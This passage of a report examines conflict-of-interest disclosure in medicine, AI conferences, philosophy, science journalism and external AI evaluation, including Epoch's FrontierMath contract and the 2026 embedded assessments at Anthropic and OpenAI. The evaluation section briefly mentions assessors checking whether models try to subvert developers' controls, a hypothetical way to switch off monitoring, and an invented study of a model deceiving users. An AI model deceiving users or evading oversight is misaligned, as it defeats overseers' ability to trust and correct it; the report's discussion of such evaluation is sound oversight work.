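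Doctors reacted more strongly in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), by Kesselheim and colleagues. The researchers sent 503 American internists short summaries of trials of three hypothetical drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder.

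The odds that the doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But company funding roughly halved those odds compared with NIH funding (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). If half of the doctors were willing to prescribe the drug after an NIH-funded trial, that ratio implies that about 34% would be willing after an otherwise identical company-funded trial.

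They marked down rigorous company trials about as much as weak ones. Some discount may be reasonable even for a trial that looks rigorous, because the Cochrane review found that standard checks of a trial's methods miss whatever causes the sponsorship effect. Still, a discount this similar looks unfair to a company that pays for an excellent trial.

Disclosure made no detectable difference to peer reviewers' ratings. In a 2019 trial, *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, John and colleagues randomly assigned 838 reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to see or not see authors' full ICMJE disclosures. The reviewers rated 1,480 manuscripts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.74 for those who saw the disclosures and 2.70 for those who didn't, a difference of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). Among manuscripts whose authors had conflicts,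 reviewers who saw the disclosures gave slightly higher scores (2.96 against 2.85), but this difference could easily be chance.

The reviewers had a whole manuscript to judge, while Kesselheim's doctors had a short summary. People may rely on the funder's name mostly when they have little else to go on. The reviewers may instead have looked harder at conflicted papers and found nothing wrong, although the trial gives no particular reason to think so.

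### When disclosure is enough

Disclosure is most useful when readers can act on it. If an evaluator publishes its methods and enough data to repeat the test, a reader who learns about a tie knows what to check. It also helps to explain how the interest could affect the work, as RAND did when it named the recommendations that might bring business to Irregular. Readers can't tell from a bare list of funders how much to discount the work, and the experiments suggest that they will often misjudge it.

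Disclosure is most likely to make experts feel free to give biased advice when the listener can't check it. An Anthropic employee who briefs a senator on a safety bill is in much the same position as the adviser with the jar, and so is a fellow paid by a donor who wants the bill to pass. Both may feel they have done their duty by naming their employer or funder. The senator would do better to ask a second expert with different ties than to guess how far to discount the first.

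Recusal is the better remedy when readers depend on a judgement they can't repeat and somebody else could make it. Readers couldn't repeat METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, because Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. In a small field, it is harder to find somebody else to make the judgement. The heart associations' compromise could help by letting a former OpenAI researcher explain to an evaluation team how OpenAI trains its models, while colleagues without ties decide what the report concludes.

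### AI conferences

AI's largest conferences have adopted some of medicine's rules. NeurIPS (2026) requires accepted papers to include a funding statement and a list of competing interests from the previous 36 months. Authors must list financial relationships of any size, such as part-time jobs, travel support or free computing power, with any organisation broadly relevant to the work. They must also list promised revenue they have not yet received. This might cover a signed job offer, which would go further than the medical form.

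The rule covers only financial relationships, so an author wouldn't have to mention an unpaid advisory role or a spouse who works at OpenAI. It also applies only to the final version of an accepted paper. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint before or during review. If the paper is prominent, many people will read the preprint months before the funding statement exists.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, is less open. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors, reviewers and editors to disclose relevant ties confidentially when they submit. This partly answers Bosten and Kleinberg, who complained that the association had no mandatory statement for authors, but readers still don't see what the authors disclose. A separate conflict policy for ACL conferences bars people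 from reviewing papers by colleagues or by anyone they have written with in the past five years. This makes the selection of papers fairer, but it doesn't address cases where a paper praises a model made by the company that funded the paper.

ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has the disclosure rules closest to medicine's. In its 2023 rules, the conference asked authors to state each funder's role in the design, data, analysis and writing, and in the decision to submit the paper.

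Much of the writing on AI safety never goes through a conference. No general rule requires authors to declare their ties in preprints, in the safety reports that companies publish with their models, or in posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some authors do it voluntarily, and evaluators such as METR and Transluce have their own policies. The gap matters least for company reports, since readers already know that OpenAI has an interest in a report on its own model. It matters more for a forum post when readers have no way of knowing about the writer's shares or grants. Journalists' codes cover some commentary, but not a researcher's personal blog.

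### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers had even fewer disclosure rules than AI researchers in July 2026. That month, Cailin O'Connor, who had worked with Bak-Coleman on industry influence, and fellow philosopher Craig Callender asked all philosophy journals to require disclosure. Technology companies now pay for philosophical work on AI through university centres, fellowships and consulting. About 170 people had signed the request when O'Connor and Callender (2026) explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. *The Journal of Philosophy* said it would consider it.

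The letter's long list of ties, as excerpted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), includes jobs, grants and investments, but also unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and "close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies". Free model access is worth including because it is common in AI and easy to overlook.

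#### Personal relationships and old papers

Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, accepts the main proposal but thinks the item on personal relationships goes too far. It does go further than medicine's disclosure rules. ICMJE recognises that personal relationships can create conflicts, but its form has no specific question about them, and the heart associations' requirements extend only to household members. NeurIPS asks about close personal relationships, but only to avoid assigning reviewers their friends' papers. Philosophy journals could require authors to name a spouse or partner at an AI company and to disclose other relationships in a confidential note to the editor. This would protect people's privacy and spare authors from deciding which of their friends are close.

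The letter also calls for retroactive disclosures. Kumar objects that this applies a norm that didn't exist when the authors submitted their work, and that a failure to disclose may deserve a correction but not a retraction. He is right about blame, because ICMJE's rules define misconduct as deliberately leaving out something the journal's form asked for, and these authors had no such form. But people still read old papers, and a short note about who paid for one would help them without accusing anyone. A retraction would make sense only if the tie had damaged the work.

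#### How much to disclose

Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties who signed the letter, worried about the burden of disclosure. He doubted he could work out who had sponsored every conference trip he had taken in the past 20 years, and he knew of no academic discipline that treats travel support as a conflict. Medicine does, since the ICMJE form has an item for it, and NeurIPS gives it as an example. Both cover only the past 36 months, which would solve most of Lin's problem. Another commenter proposed a public register that each philosopher would update and papers could cite.

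Lin also asked why journals should ask only about financial interests, when political and religious commitments can bias research too. *Science*, which the letter cites as a model, already asks authors to disclose relevant personal beliefs. O'Connor replied that companies differ because they often fund research systematically to protect a dangerous product. Lin answered that churches and political parties sometimes do something similar. The more practical difference is that readers can often infer a philosopher's beliefs from the paper, but not who paid for it.

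#### Which money distorts philosophy

Kumar's main objection is that the letter focuses on the wrong bias. He thinks most philosophical work on AI is already hostile to it, because journals and funders reward people who find problems. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and favours work on social justice, seems to him a bigger source of bias than Google. Kumar describes himself as enthusiastic about AI, takes no money from AI companies, and discloses that the Templeton Foundation partly funded a grant for the essay.

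Callender replied that a minority can have a large effect. Most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer had public or charitable funding, yet a small amount of industry work still caused a great deal of confusion. So Kumar's count of papers, even if correct, doesn't settle the matter. But the smoking example doesn't show that philosophers with AI money are having the same effect, and neither side measured whether funding changes what philosophers conclude. Disclosure would make it possible to study that. It would also reveal grants from Mellon and from AI safety donors, if journals apply the letter's wording on research funding to every funder with an interest in the subject.

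#### What might come next

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether bans would follow, since O'Connor and Callender call it a "first step". Callender said they were asking only for transparency, although he personally thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco. He also mentioned options in between, such as the special review that the University of California requires before it accepts tobacco money. Kumar still worries that philosophers who believe AI is as harmful as tobacco will not be satisfied with a note at the end of an article. Some may well want more, but journals can deal with that risk by promising in their disclosure policies that a disclosed tie will not count against a paper.

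### Medicine and AI safety compared

| | Medicine | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' ties | Published with the article; ICMJE's form mostly covers 36 months | NeurIPS publishes financial ties from 36 months; ACL keeps disclosures confidential; preprints and forum posts have no general rule |
| Funder's role | ICMJE requires a statement, including limits on publication | ACM FAccT has asked for one; most other writing has no such rule |
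| Independent record of payments | Open Payments, with $14.67 billion reported for 2025 | None, though some funders and evaluators publish their own figures |
| Missing results | Journals require registration before a trial starts | No general requirement to register evaluations |
| People who judge | Reviewers and editors withdraw; conflicted heart panel members can't vote | Conferences exclude conflicted reviewers; evaluators write their own recusal rules |
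| Ties to competitors | Count as relevant on heart panels | AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's stake but doesn't bar its control |
| Family | Heart panels count everyone related in the household | AEF-1 covers shares held by spouses and dependants; METR also applies its outsider test |
| Job talks | No specific question on ICMJE's form | No specific question in AEF-1; NeurIPS asks about promised revenue |
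| Deliberate omission | Misconduct under ICMJE's rules; possible removal from a heart panel | Depends on the conference or evaluator; usually no penalty for a blog or forum post |

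## Disclosure in science journalism and AI commentary

Most people learn about new research from the news, so a disclosure in a medical journal helps them only if a reporter passes it on. Journalism has no equivalent of the disclosure form that medical editors use. Instead, science reporters have a duty to deal with their own ties and to find out about those of the people they quote. Editors enforce these duties, and reporters also follow them for fear of damaging their reputations.

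### What the codes require

Under the code of the American National Association of Science Writers (2014), members should check their sources for conflicts of interest, try to avoid conflicts of their own, and disclose any they can't avoid. The code sets no time limits or dollar thresholds.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Statement of Principles* is much more demanding about sources. Reporters should routinely ask the people they interview about "relevant financial, advocacy, personal or other interests", weigh the answers and disclose them. They should also investigate who sponsors patient groups and health nonprofits. An AI reporter who followed this rule would ask campaign groups about their donors as well as professors about their company grants. Health reporters themselves should have no financial interest in any company in a field related to their story, including competitors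 of the companies they cover.

The World Federation of Science Journalists (WFSJ) has more detailed rules on reporters' own ties. Under its *Guiding Principles for Journalists Covering Science* (2024), a reporter with a "personal, financial, ideological or other" interest should try to discuss it with an editor before starting work, and may have to give up the story. WFSJ gives the example of a reporter whose close relatives or friends own shares in a company or have a role in it. Reporters should also look into who funds an organisation before they accept its grants or prizes. However, the principles don't explicitly tell reporters to ask sources who funds them.

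These codes depend heavily on an editor, which a newsletter writer who works alone doesn't have. Editors also can't act on a tie that nobody mentions. In the National Association of Science Writers' *Conflicts of Interest Guidance for Science Writers*, the freelancer Kendall Powell, who also does public relations work, describes telling editors about anything with "the slightest whiff of a conflict". Powell lost a handful of assignments at most over 17 years by doing this. More often, the editor just added a disclosure to the story.

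### What news stories leave out

Reporters often fail in the second duty. In a review of 306 American news stories about company-funded drug studies, 130 (42%) didn't mention the funding. The studies had appeared in five leading medical journals between 2004 and 2008. Editors seemed unaware of the problem, since 88% of those who answered a survey said their papers always or often reported company funding. Only three of 92 newspapers had a written policy that required it.

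Reporters also often fail to disclose the financial ties of the experts and studies they cite. *Coverage by the news media of the benefits and risks of medications* (2000) found 85 stories that cited an expert or study with a published financial tie to the drug's maker. Only 33 of them (39%) mentioned the tie.

In *Reporting Science and Conflicts of Interest in the Lay Press*, Cook, Boyd and colleagues (2007) looked beyond medicine, reading 1,152 American newspaper stories on subjects from cloning to climate change. The stories named a funder 38% of the time and a researcher's financial tie 11% of the time. None of the 109 stories on global warming mentioned a tie. Some researchers presumably had none, so Cook and colleagues also traced 73 of the journal articles behind stories that mentioned no ties. Twenty of those articles (27%) had disclosed a tie, which the reporters could have found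 by reading the full article.

The most recent of these studies, Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases*, followed health research from journals to press releases to the news, mostly in Britain:

| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles that named a funder | 94% | 84% |
| Press releases that named a funder | 29% | 52% |
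| News stories that named a funder | 9% | 10% |
| News stories that mentioned a conflict the authors had declared | 1% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying. Over the two years combined, 494 news stories covered papers with declared conflicts of interest, and four mentioned the conflict. The figures for funding look much worse than in the American review, but most of these studies had no company money, and a reporter may reasonably leave out a government grant. But even among stories about company-funded studies, only 17% mentioned the funding in 2011, and none of the 27 did in 2015.

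In 2011, reporters named a funder 22% of the time when the press release did and 7% of the time when it didn't. In 2015, the figures were 16% and 2%. Sumner and colleagues think the press releases were partly responsible, although their study can't prove it. If they are right, universities and AI laboratories could improve news coverage simply by adding a line on funding to every announcement. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for AI news, where reporters often work from preprints and company blog posts that have no disclosure statement to copy.

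### Licensing deals and lawsuits

By January 2025 OpenAI had financial ties to 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Its deal with Axios was the first in which it paid for newsrooms directly, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had recently complained about the "welfare-state mentality" of media companies that begged OpenAI and Google for money.

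Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) includes a note about Axios' deal with OpenAI, under which OpenAI can use part of Axios' archive, helps pay for its expansion into several cities, and supplies some AI tools. The note ends with "Axios has editorial independence." This is a good disclosure because it describes what each side gets. However, it omits the sums, which would show how much Axios would lose if OpenAI ended the deal, and readers can't check the claim of independence. The same note would be relevant to Axios' reporting on METR's investigation of OpenAI.

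Other publishers, including *The New York Times* and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A licence gives a publisher a reason to go easy on OpenAI and a lawsuit gives it a reason to be hard on the company, so publishers should disclose both. Reporters usually gain nothing personally from either, so any pressure would have to come through the publisher. A copyright lawsuit also has little direct bearing on whether a model is dangerous, but readers can judge its relevance only if the article mentions the lawsuit.

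OpenAI also supports journalism through other organisations. It added $10 million to a programme of AI fellowships in local news, half of it in credits for its own products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Credits can create a longer dependence than cash, because a newsroom that builds its work around OpenAI's tools will still need them after the credits run out. OpenAI has also begun working with two American journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026), whose students may later report on the company.

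### The Tarbell Center and its donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that pays for reporters to cover AI. It trains its fellows for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine, with a possible one-year extension. The center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $135,000 and past hosts including CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gets most of its money from donors who worry about AI. Manifund's page on the center lists about $26 million in grants since 2022, 89% of that from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or 0.6%.

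That small grant caused the best-known dispute. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a Semafor article, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the connection and that NBC quietly added a disclosure. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

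OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the funding. The institute was a subject of the story and had helped to fund the organisation that paid the story's author, and the WFSJ principles call for disclosing such a link to both the editor and the audience. But Crosson also had a point, since an omitted disclosure doesn't make a story false, and Tani describes OpenAI as frustrated with who had paid for the story, not with the reporting.

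#### The safeguards

Tarbell has one firewall between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it funds. It names donors who give more than $10,000. Fellows answer to editors at the host newsroom, and Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose the support. These rules are close to the standard for American nonprofit news. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* sets out that standard, which gives donors no right to review or influence articles. The disclosure request is Tarbell's weakest rule because a newsroom can forget it. NBC added its disclosure only after a complaint.

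Firewalls also can't remove a donor's influence over who gets hired. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism says on its website that it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Yet in a fundraising appeal, it listed journalists' scepticism about large-scale risks from AI among the reasons newsrooms neglect the subject, and hoped that every major newsroom would have a team with a deep understanding of those risks. An organisation with that aim could easily favour applicants who worry about those risks without interfering in any article, much as drug companies funded researchers whose methods already suited them.

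Tarbell's output gives some reason for confidence. Tani found that its fellows had produced real scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* page names Coefficient Giving as the main funder. Transformer has still printed criticism of both Public First and Coefficient Giving. These examples show that Transformer can publish things its funder may dislike, but they don't show how often it does.

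Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell after several of its reporters had interviewed him. He wrote that they had read the papers, asked critical questions and made fewer mistakes than most journalists. His praise is useful evidence because he could check their accuracy. But his recommendation also meant that a likely source for future articles had helped fund the people who might write them. Tarbell has since returned all the money from the fundraising appeal because of an unrelated dispute with its host, Manifund.

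Tani ended by suggesting that editors consider carefully before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. He also disclosed that Semafor itself had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. A media ethics expert he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

#### From reporters to whole newsrooms

Tarbell is now moving from paying individual reporters to funding newsrooms. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it plans to spend $10 million on this by the end of 2027. The first grants gave NPR $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics and money. The new grants usually range from $50,000 to $500,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Tarbell's earlier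 grants for reporting projects were at most $20,000.

The larger grants make recusal harder. An editor can reassign a story when one fellow has a conflict, but if Tarbell helps pay for the whole desk, everyone on it has the same tie. NPR's desk might well cover Coefficient Giving's political influence, and it would then be reporting on its funder's main donor.

Donors with a different outlook also fund AI reporting. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announces up to $25,000 for each of nine journalists and criticises technology companies for pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". Each fellow must also carry out a plan to bring their findings to communities and policymakers, which is closer to advocacy than anything in Tarbell's published rules. A Pulitzer fellow who writes that fears of extinction are overblown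 should disclose the fellowship for the same reason as a Tarbell fellow who writes that those fears are justified.

### Partners and paid creators

A journalist's relationships can matter as much as the employer's deals. In 2025 Newton regularly told the audience of *Hard Fork*, the *New York Times* podcast he then hosted with Roose, that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, and Roose would mention the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. The disclosures took a few seconds, and the two ties might have biased the show in different directions.

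When a story is about a partner's employer, the WFSJ principles suggest that the reporter go beyond disclosure and first ask an editor whether to cover it at all. Newton also publishes his own newsletter, Platformer, where he makes that decision himself. On a podcast with two hosts, the other host could do the interview with Anthropic's chief executive.

Online creators have even fewer checks, and groups on both sides of the AI debate pay them. The Future of Life Institute has funded creators who explain the dangers of AI, and Build American AI, the nonprofit in the industry-backed Leading the Future network, has paid influencers to spread its message. American advertising rules require creators to disclose that a company paid them to praise a product, but it is much less clear that the rules cover payment for opinions about AI policy.

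If a group supports a creator's channel for a year, the money may influence videos that carry no sponsorship label. Creators should therefore state who pays them, whether the money was for this video or for their work in general, and whether the payer approved the script. They should do so whether the payer wants AI to slow down or speed up.

### Scholars who write about policy

Scholars' articles on AI policy often go through neither a medical journal's disclosure form nor a news editor's questions. Casper and colleagues criticised one such article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), for leaving out the company affiliations of five authors, including Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which new AI rules might affect.

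The only reply that Casper and colleagues record is a note added to the article in October 2024, stating that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the article gave only their personal views. The note is barely an improvement, because without the names of the affiliations readers can't tell which recommendations to examine more closely. If they knew that an author helps to run AI research at Meta, they could look harder at any recommendation that would spare Meta trouble.

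Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which goes too far. The five are well known, and anyone who searched their names would have found the companies. But a congressional aide shouldn't have to look up seventeen people before reading an article about what Congress should do. A line for each author, like the note *Fortune* printed under Desai's article on AI assurance, would have been enough. By the same standard, the line should mention any grants from donors who favour stricter rules.

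### Asking scientists about company money

In their paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that technology reporters routinely ask scientists whether they have received industry funding or resources. Health reporters already have this duty under their association's principles, but the studies of news coverage suggest that many ignore it.

The question is more necessary in technology because so few publications disclose company funding. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received funding or fellowships from the company, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge money from Meta. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one person can write many papers and some fellows may have published nothing relevant, but a thousand researchers would normally produce far more than 472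 papers. Some authors who named a company as a funder also declared that they had no competing interests.

Health reporters can also search Open Payments. The Lown Institute's *We help journalists avoid reliance on sources with financial conflicts of interest* describes another tool, a list of experts without industry ties that the website HealthNewsReview.org kept for years for reporters to call. A similar list for AI would be easy to get wrong. If it excluded only people with company funding, it would present researchers who depend on grants from Coefficient Giving as having no ties.

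A reporter could cover both kinds of tie in less than a minute with one question: "In the past three years, have you had money, shares, computing credits or special access from an AI company, or funding from a group that campaigns on AI?" Reporters should ask this of scientists who play down a danger as well as those who warn about it. Deciding what to print is harder. Cook and colleagues point out that reporters face deadlines and word limits, and a list of every conference trip would bore readers without informing them. Reporters should print the ties that someone could reasonably connect to the claim in the story.

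### A model disclosure

Suppose a reporter writes about a laboratory's finding that a new OpenAI model deceives its users. The article quotes a professor who disputes the finding. The reporter, the study and the professor are all invented, and so are the payments. The disclosure could read:

> The Tarbell Center pays my salary until May, and its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the laboratory that ran this study. None of the three saw the article before publication. Professor Lena Osei, who disputes the study, received $80,000 from OpenAI for research in 2025 and says she owns no shares in AI companies.

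The first words identify who pays the reporter and show that the payment is current. The date matters because a fellow whose salary ends in May might hope for an extension.

Mentioning the laboratory shows readers why the tie is relevant to this article. "The Tarbell Center supports our journalism" would be true, but few readers would guess from it that the same donor had paid for the research. In experiments, people who learn about a conflict of interest often misjudge how far to discount the advice, so it helps to tell them which claim the conflict might affect.

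The statement that nobody saw the article before publication rules out one form of control, but the reporter could still have chosen the subject to please a funder.

In the second sentence, the reporter applies the same standard to the critic. Without it, readers might distrust the study and trust Osei, although she has taken money from the company whose model she is defending. The amount and the year let readers distinguish a recent research grant from a lunch it bought her long ago. The word "says" shows that the information about her shares comes from Osei herself, since the reporter has no public register to check.

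## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the company it examines

An evaluator can disclose that it depends on a company, but the company still decides what the evaluator sees. The company gives the evaluator access to its models, data or offices, and in return it gets a judgement that outsiders trust more than its own. If the company dislikes the judgement, it can offer less access next time or invite another evaluator.

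The company has something to lose too. If Anthropic ended its work with METR a week after a harsh report, journalists would notice and wonder what it was hiding. They would probably not notice if Anthropic took two weeks to answer each request for data. METR would notice, so it matters a lot whether METR is free to disclose the delays.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, signed a contract without that freedom. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch kept most of the problems unpublished so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

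In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. The contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and would have the solutions to all but about 50. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them.

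Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's figure came from an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. A company can also benefit from seeing a benchmark without training on it, because its engineers can choose between versions of a model with those problems in mind.

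Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors about funding and data access from the start. It now states that OpenAI owns the problems, and it disclosed that OpenAI also paid for a harder set added in 2025. Epoch withheld 50 solutions from OpenAI, so it can check whether a model does worse on problems whose answers the company never had. These are good remedies, and Epoch could have used them in 2024. The secrecy clause did more damage than the funding, because readers who knew about OpenAI's role that December could have asked for a score on those 50 problems before believing the 25% score.

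### The agreements of autumn 2026

The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made with evaluators in autumn 2026 have no such clause, and the evaluators themselves have described many of the terms.

Anthropic's earlier terms with METR were stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they knew few other secrets that Anthropic might have wanted to remove.

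On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's November report describes a broader power, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Nearly everything an evaluator learns through employee-like access is non-public, so the broader wording gives Anthropic a great deal of control over the evidence METR can publish.

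OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Apollo gave its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
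| Staff | Six people with access; the first assessment took the time of about two and a half | Six | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good |
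| Contact with employees | About fifteen interviews | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | No right to interviews among the published terms |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto the report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and a delay, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions and a delay; no results on internal-only models |
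| Conflicts and cooling-off | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its shares; METR follows its own policy | OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | The same protocols, and OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts |
| Right to describe limits | METR can say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings relied on it | Apollo can explain its conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined |

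OpenAI's right to ask for a delay has a parallel in computer security, where researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before making it public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix the problems assessors found before they were published. A delay makes sense if Apollo discovers a way to switch off OpenAI's monitoring, but it makes less sense if Transluce concludes that one of OpenAI's tests doesn't measure deception, because publishing that finding wouldn't help anyone attack the company.

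Apollo's most unusual rule covers conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for it in the records. If OpenAI declined and the records didn't settle it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not that the monitor was off. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the facts that are hardest to find in any other way. An engineer who isn't on the approved list also can't raise a serious concern with Apollo without OpenAI hearing of it.

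Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish those results. This is a serious gap, because much of the case for embedded evaluators rests on risks that arise before release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce can complain to it about access or redactions. If METR can do the same, its complaints will go to a committee that includes the husband of one of METR's investigators.

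METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which will examine the monitors.

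Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps to train a model isn't in a good position to judge it. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a firm that has had one offer of that size might hope for another. OpenAI's main rival has also invested in Goodfire in the past.

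### What Sam Altman promised

On 12 September, Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the field. The November agreements offer less access than Altman described, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, described gaps in the access of OpenAI's outside assessors in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says each assessor has a narrow scope, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed.

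OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

Ahmad's description and Von Arx's are compatible. Few outsiders see a model's raw reasoning or the intermediate versions from its training, and OpenAI's assessors will see some of both. But an assessor with access to one training run will mostly find problems in that run, whereas an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to investigate. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible evaluators, and finds it plausible that the pilot meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,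 in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He also concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise, and he is right on the published terms.

The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had fired three safety employees earlier in the autumn. They later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. When the company announced the pilot, he wrote that Altman's phrase had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI presents the pilot as a first phase, and Transluce says the two have agreed to plan a fuller assessment with broader access for early 2027.

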